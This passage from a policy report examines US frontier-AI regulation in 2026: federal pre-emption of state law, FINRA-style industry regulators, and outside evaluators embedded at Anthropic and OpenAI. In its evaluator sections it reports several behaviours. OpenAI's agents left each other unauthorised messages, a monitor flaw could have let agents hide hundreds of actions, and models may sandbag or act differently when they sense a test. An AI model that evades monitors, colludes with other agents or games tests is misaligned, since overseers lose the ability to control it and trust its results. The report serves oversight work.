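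Those three laws would lose most of their content, including the Illinois audit. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. California's new rules for auditors would probably survive too, since they regulate the auditors and do not require developers to hire one. The June draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July bill would probably leave that law in place because it is not specifically about catastrophic risk.

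A state could argue in court that obligations already in force when Congress acts are not "new." The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, and the bill bars states from enforcing covered laws as well as adopting them.

The bill's ban on state rules would protect anyone who builds an AI model, but its federal duties would begin only at 10^26 operations. A developer just below that threshold would have no federal duties, and a state could not require it to have a catastrophic-risk framework.

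The override also has no delayed starting date, so states would have to stop enforcing their frontier rules as soon as the bill became law. The federal government would have up to 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish frameworks under the federal law. Even if the Under Secretary licensed a verifier after only 180 days, the largest companies would have another year to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive for six months after that, two years after the bill became law. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

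### One national rule or a backstop

The sponsors argue for a single standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Differences between states can be costly even when each rule is reasonable, because a company has to work out which definitions and deadlines apply. A federal agency could also use classified intelligence about threats and could stop a model nationwide.

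Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the December conference that differing rules burden smaller companies most. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's assumptions.

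These arguments are much stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate many other AI matters, such as child protection. On catastrophic risk, California, New York and Illinois already use nearly the same definitions and requirements. Small businesses also do not train models with 10^26 operations. A frontier developer could handle the main differences between the state laws by following the 72-hour deadline everywhere and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires.

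The companies are partly responsible for that similarity. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called the approach "reverse federalism" because matching state laws can create a national standard before Congress does.

States are a useful backstop because a federal regulator can fail. If the Under Secretary lacked staff, or a president told the commerce secretary to go easy on American companies, state officials could still act under their own laws. The FRONTIER Act preserves part of this protection by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue over federal violations. But they could not respond to a new danger with a stricter rule or replace a weak federal standard.

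Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that its broad override of state law made it "net-negative as written". The July bill addresses some of that criticism because it would override fewer state laws. But it worsens the problem in another way, because states would regain the power they lost only if Congress passed a new statute.

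A federal minimum, or "floor", would keep the main benefit of a national rule and let states go further. Its disadvantage is that courts would have to decide which law was more protective. A state might require reports sooner than the federal law does, say within 24 hours, but cover fewer kinds of incident. Comparing individual duties instead of whole statutes would solve much of this problem.

### The December 2025 executive order

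Congress has repeatedly declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach an override to the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursued the same goal without new legislation.

The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It did not cancel any state law. A president can ask a court to strike one down, but needs a legal basis, such as a conflict with a federal statute or the Constitution. There is no federal statute on frontier AI safety that SB 53 could conflict with.

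On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides measures like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The federal campaign may therefore influence states through the cost and uncertainty of litigation, even if its legal theory is weak.

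### After the midterm elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the original package could be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at a minimum of 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with three important changes:

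- State laws that protect the public better than the federal law would survive.
- Federal officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would fill the gap between a bad report and an emergency order.
- The Commerce Department would get an Office of AI Security, which would partly answer the criticism that the Under Secretary had no office to run.

Trahan had not released the full text of the new version by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

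The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Trahan would then have to reintroduce hers. Democrats have less reason to accept the July compromise now that they can write the House's version, and Rebecca Kern, a technology policy journalist, expects they could hold out for stronger safeguards.

The Democrats cannot pass a bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump could also veto it, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. In March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a bill that lets California and Illinois demand more. Trahan's revision improves the July bill's design but may lose the Republican votes and the presidential signature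 it needs.

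## Proposals for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier. In the summer of 2026, the White House considered having AI developers jointly pay for a single body to examine them all. This body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbroking firms.

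FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the legal researcher Thomas (2026) notes that Congress has also used this model to regulate futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for customers generally has to join FINRA, pay its fees and obey its rules. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy. Congress did not generally require such firms to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983.

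FINRA drafts its own rules and submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for approval. The SEC can add to the rules or delete parts of them, though it rarely does. Once a rule is in force, FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that does not, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Under this arrangement, funding comes from a common pool and firms cannot choose their inspectors, two of the reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But the firms still have a say in running the regulator. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent association with one. The industry governors need the support of only two public governors to win a vote of the full board.

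FINRA's record is mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new work in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people from the industry, so the figures suggest it tolerated too many repeat offenders. But FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, so customers can check them, and the study did not compare FINRA with a government regulator, which might have done no better.

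### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI, modelled on FINRA and under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

The plan would cover any model that reached certain scores on benchmarks, standard tests of ability that the body would choose and keep up to date. This avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and one that deliberately underperforms could escape the rules.

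Review would work as follows:

1. Developers voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release.
2. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
3. The body revises the tests, perhaps every quarter, and replaces those that have become too easy.
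4. Once the process has proved reliable, a model must pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Quarterly revision would be more frequent than California's yearly review of its definitions. Developers would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to write its own later and keep them secret so that companies cannot train their models to pass them.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need an exemption. Hassabis does not say what evidence would justify a slowdown or whether a company could refuse to take part.

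A more immediate weakness is that the reviews are timed to release. A review 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test.

### What Thomas's design adds

Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April. His July article works out many of the details that Hassabis left open, starting with who has to join. At first, membership would be compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The supervising agency, rather than the body itself, would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test, so that existing members couldn't set the boundary to suit themselves. The agency could also require a company to join if it had arranged its affairs to avoid the rules.

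Choosing the supervising agency is harder. The SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models before release and coordinates with other agencies. That part would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and does not regulate, but stay in the Commerce Department. He admits that the department traditionally promotes industry.

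The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. As at FINRA, the industry would have a majority if two independents sided with it. Member companies would elect the industry governors, so no company would have a permanent seat. A new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most existing independents. Thomas thinks this would produce people whom both sides respect, but it would also let the industry block any candidate known for being strict. Letting the independents choose their own successors, subject to the supervisor's veto, would prevent this.

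An industry body might write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. To prevent this, the supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, it could have given the body 60 days to propose rules for monitoring internal tests. The electricity regulator can ask its industry body for a standard on a given subject but, according to Thomas, cannot impose consequences for a poor response.

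Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an industry body. Under his design, examiners would audit a developer's work from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer deployed them only in-house, which would cover some of what Hassabis's plan misses. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of released models. A developer could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. Thomas does not explain whether a model could stay on sale during those appeals, which might take months.

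### Million-dollar engineers and a levy on computing

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. The June draft of the federal AI bill authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which at that price would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computing. A self-regulatory organisation can pay market salaries because it is outside the civil service.

The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of spending would raise $200 million. Because all users of computing would contribute, no single developer could threaten the body's budget. The law would set minimum and maximum rates. The levy would not be entirely neutral, however, because Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

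Thomas would also have each developer name safety officers, who would form a joint committee and could warn the body's board directly about new risks. They might need a licence from the body to approve a safety test. An officer who could lose that licence would have a personal reason to resist pressure from managers, and could take the licence to another employer. But like Boeing's certification staff, the officers would still depend on their employer for pay.

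Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies and other resellers could offer a foreign model only after the body had certified the version they sold in the United States. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the company deploying the model would have to use a version on an approved list and declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. These rules could stop a bank from using an unsafe model, but would do little about a criminal who had already downloaded one. Thomas concedes that they would work better for businesses than for individuals.

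Congress could instead give a government agency industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. Thomas replies that Congress has never given all three to an agency that regulates directly, but has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. This is a practical argument for the FINRA model, and it does not settle whether a well-funded public agency would be better.

### Private rules and presidential control

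American courts limit the power the government can give to private organisations. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a self-regulatory organisation's rules cannot take effect without a government agency's approval. Some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to edit them.

FINRA's dispute with the brokerage firm Alpine Securities shows how the doctrine affects enforcement. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Hoefer concludes in the Washington Examiner that an AI body could test models and recommend action, but a government agency should review serious sanctions before they take effect.

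That review would take time. A model that has not yet gone on sale can stay off the market while the agency decides, though the delay costs the developer money. But if customers are already using the model, the public bears the risk during the review, so the supervisor would need its own emergency power to suspend a released model.

The Supreme Court's June ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the case for a private board, because it means the president could dismiss the head of a new AI agency no matter how Congress designed the agency. Thomas argues that the board of a non-profit body would be outside the president's control. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

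But the nondelegation doctrine limits how much this can achieve. The supervising agency has to approve the body's rules, and a president who can dismiss the agency's head can influence those approvals. The White House could press the agency to reject a rule that a favoured company disliked, though it could not easily order the board to pass that company's model.

Thomas would limit the agency to certain subjects and require it to invite comments, give reasons and defend its decisions in court. These procedures would not stop a determined president from interfering, but they would leave a public record of the interference. There was no such record at first when the government suspended Fable 5.

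### What the companies proposed in June

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a framework for federal regulation in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

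Amodei would let either a government agency or licensed private organisations do the testing, so his comparison with aviation specifies who can stop a release but not who inspects the model. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX.

According to Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The spending threshold could bring in a well-funded start-up with few sales, which the state laws do not cover. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they could hurt a large company more than the states' fixed maximums would. But developers would hire their own evaluators, as under the FRONTIER Act.

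According to Thomas, Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. OpenAI argued for building on CAISI because the office already had the core expertise. Thomas's design combines the two ideas by putting an industry body like Google's under a supervisor built from CAISI.

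| Plan | Who writes the rules or tests | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Standards body, at first in consultation with developers | Standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Thomas | Industry body; government supervisor approves rules and can write its own | Industry body's examiners | A model must pass the body's tests before deployment; supervisor can suspend it later |
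| Amodei | Law names four risks; evaluators work to set standards | Government agency or authorised private organisations | Government |

### How a few companies could capture the regulator

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to favour the firms it regulates, is a greater danger for an AI body than for FINRA. There are few frontier developers, and each would supply a large share of the budget if they funded the body through fees. A levy on computing would weaken the influence this gives them, but they would still have other ways to influence the regulator.

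Capture could happen without anyone acting dishonestly. Suppose the body needs a test for whether models can help a novice make a weapon:

1. Its staff ask the developers for advice because few other people have worked on the newest models.
2. Each developer recommends the methods it already uses, which its own models pass.
3. The staff accept many of the recommendations, partly because they are technically reasonable and partly because the best-paid jobs in their field are at these companies.
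4. Public governors without the expertise to challenge the test approve it.
5. The government supervisor, which has even fewer experts, approves it too.

The developers then pass a test that requires little more than they were already doing. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) adds that a board can change even if its formal balance does not. Public governors may acquire new conflicts of interest, and the board's attention may shift away from the public's priorities, which critics of FINRA call "composition drift".

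The body could also be too strict with outsiders. The largest developers might support expensive tests that they could afford but a new competitor could not. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protected them from competition. Public governors who insisted on demanding tests would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

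Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that disliked its rating could hire another agency, while a developer could not leave a compulsory body. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might compete by being lenient. A single regulator would avoid that risk, but its members would still collectively influence it.

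Thomas expects rivalry between the companies to lead some of them to support strict rules. A developer with strong protections against biological misuse would gain from a strict rule on them, because its competitors would have to catch up. But this works only where the companies' interests differ. All of them might oppose letting examiners watch their internal training runs, for example, leaving no member with a reason to argue for it.

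### Safeguards against capture

Nguyen and colleagues propose the most ambitious safeguard, splitting the regulator's work in three. One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without funding from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, perhaps with expertise from the research organisation RAND on national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology on civil rights.

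This would make it much harder for developers to write their own tests. But neutral funding is hard to find, since public funds depend on Congress and private donors may have interests of their own. Dividing the work could also lead to disputes, because a developer that fails a test may blame the definition or the equipment rather than its model.

Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they have not released. A company that disliked a finding could not then quietly withdraw its models from testing. Their proposal would also set rules in advance for which results the public, the developer and the intelligence agencies could see. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies.

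In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer proposes that any compulsory scheme should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Lawmakers would then have to consider whether the regulator had improved security or become a cartel. The deadline would also give companies that wanted to escape regulation a chance to lobby against renewal.

None of these measures directly tests whether the examiners' results are right. The supervisor could do that by rechecking a random sample of those results, as was done in Gujarat. Thomas would already let the supervisor examine and punish the industry body, so these checks would fit his design.

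### How the Treasury-backed plan stalled

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took an interest in AI regulation partly because banks warned him that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve systems that carry payments between banks, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026).

On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Technology and financial companies would both help set safety standards, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. 杨's Chinese summary of the report, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, notes that it was still unclear which tests the regulator would run and what the SEC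 would do.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk had praised Hassabis's similar proposal, published three days earlier. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

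Trump did not agree to create the body. The *Wall Street Journal*, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, attributed the failure to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its anonymous sources said that the three had spoken to Trump separately, and that they were concerned about who would sit on the body and feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

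All three had commercial reasons to object. Zuckerberg and Musk run competing AI developers, and Huang sells chips to the industry. But the body's membership was undecided, and the fear of capture was reasonable. Bessent himself told a House committee in September that the large developers must not have "regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He also opposed exempting them from liability for harm.

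On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with six companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Baker Botts, the signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The accord therefore gives industry a part in setting standards, as FINRA does, but lacks the compulsory membership, government approval of rules and penalties that give FINRA its authority.

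Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House had still not announced a FINRA-style regulator.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force could revive the idea in its report, due around 1 February. The force's chairman, Jay Clayton, led the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. But he argued in September that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. The force's charter also warns against overregulation, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

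## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

By early December 2026, none of the new regulators proposed in Washington existed, but outside evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had promised in September to give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees. How much these evaluators can establish depends on what the company lets them see.

### What each depth of access can show

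| What the evaluator can see | A claim this can support | A claim this cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | The product refused 500 requests for help with a weapon | The model does not know how to help |
| The model with its safeguards off | The model gave novices little help in a particular test | Staff use the model safely inside the company |
| Internal documents and staff | Executives saw the test results before they approved the release | The company has disclosed every training run |
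| Training runs and internal use | Agents did not evade monitoring in the records examined | Nobody, human or AI, has altered those records |

An outsider with a public account tests the model and its safeguards together. If the product refuses a request, the outsider cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Testing with the safeguards switched off shows whether the model has the knowledge, which matters because an attacker may later find a way around the safeguards.

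Neither kind of test shows how the company makes decisions. To learn that, an evaluator needs meeting minutes, internal messages and interviews. An evaluator with access to training runs and the company's internal use of its models could also notice trouble early, such as the unauthorised messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other in May.

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose also depend on how much the auditor takes on trust. For example, an auditor might take a company's word that it has no model more dangerous than the ones it has disclosed.

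- At AAL-1, an auditor can confirm that a disclosed model performed as reported, but has to accept the company's list of models.
- At AAL-2, the auditor can compare the list with records of computing use and interviews with staff. This can show that the company's safety process covers every model in its records, but not that the records are complete.
- At AAL-3, continuous monitoring could show that no secret training run took place during the audit, unless the company had compromised the monitoring.
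- At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter, except by methods that nobody had thought to check for.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

A voluntary standard called AEF-1 sets a lower bar. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published it as a checklist for evaluators to show that they had a baseline of independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. A report that meets the standard can therefore support the claim that the evaluator tested a model under reasonable conditions,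 but not the claim that staff followed the company's safety policy while building it.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint test, in 2024, which compared an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The new version completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

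The institutes published these results, so outsiders could use them as a baseline for later models. But they do not always announce their own findings. For example, Anthropic disclosed CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

Government testers can find faults that a developer has missed. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security weaknesses that it first thought were useless to an attacker, but by combining them with another technique, it built an attack that worked about half the time. A tester with less time, or without specialists in both conventional security and AI agents, might have reported the weaknesses as harmless.

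Neither institute can compel a company to submit a model or stop a release. If CAISI finds a serious danger, it must rely on the developer to act voluntarily or on another official to use a separate power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. Both institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers' fees, but they still need a developer's consent to see its next model, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

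### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on risks could keep up. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and international coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it.

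Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would test models and their safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

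Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the technology.

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, is a more independent choice. It takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, including UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it has accepted free computing power from OpenAI.

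Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The terms followed a dispute. A Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

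Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter if a design change made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

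Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, but Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

Six evaluators may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that a team this size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with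 rotating staff. Six is still more than the three or four people per company in the EU's evaluation unit, and METR's staff can look for problems without first sending a formal request.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
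- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Alignment means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour.

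Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to verification. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and it could end up judging a training run it helped fix.

Apollo Research sets out the clearest terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under these terms, six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

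The agreement is stricter about conversations with OpenAI's employees. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This prevents a careless remark from becoming an official finding. But conversations may be the only evidence of why a manager ignored a warning, and OpenAI could refuse to confirm what was said. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

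| | Pilot at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | Two | Six | Six |
| Main limits on access | On-site escort; access to some technical staff | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and records; OpenAI chooses which staff to make available |
| What they may publish | A broad summary | Findings, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports, with limits on evidence from staff |
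| Can they disclose redactions? | No | Yes | They can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. These terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for less.

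The best evidence that inside access works comes from a pilot at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. Testers with only a public account would have had almost no chance of finding that weakness.

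OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. After the pilot, OpenAI therefore had much stronger reason than outsiders to trust its system.

Other investigations may reveal more about past failures. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week as the November announcement, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations. Apollo's study of internal use may cover some of the same events.

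### Why tests stop working

An evaluator with excellent access to a model can still lack a good test for it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had already estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

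A test needs tasks that some models fail. If a collection had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would raise a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. If a model completed all five, the result would not show whether it could manage tasks of 20 hours or 200. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but they also have to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison, and the next model may be released before this work is finished.

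Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. A model that behaves well in a test might therefore behave worse in ordinary use, and more of the same tests cannot establish whether it does.

Embedded evaluators can look for better evidence by comparing a model's conduct in tests with records of its work inside the company, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. They can also compare versions saved during training to see when a behaviour appeared. Apollo plans to study both training and internal use, and will examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine their developers' controls. If it would not, finding no sign of such an attempt in the records of internal use would be less reassuring.

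### Whether staff understand AI-run research

Outside evaluators get much of their information from employees, who increasingly leave the details of their research to AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August. By its definition, Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The person can approve the result without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had risen while human reviewers' comments per line had fallen. The rate was much lower still for code submitted by automated accounts, although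 fewer comments could mean cleaner code.

They propose comprehension audits to test whether someone still understands the work. An audit would proceed as follows:

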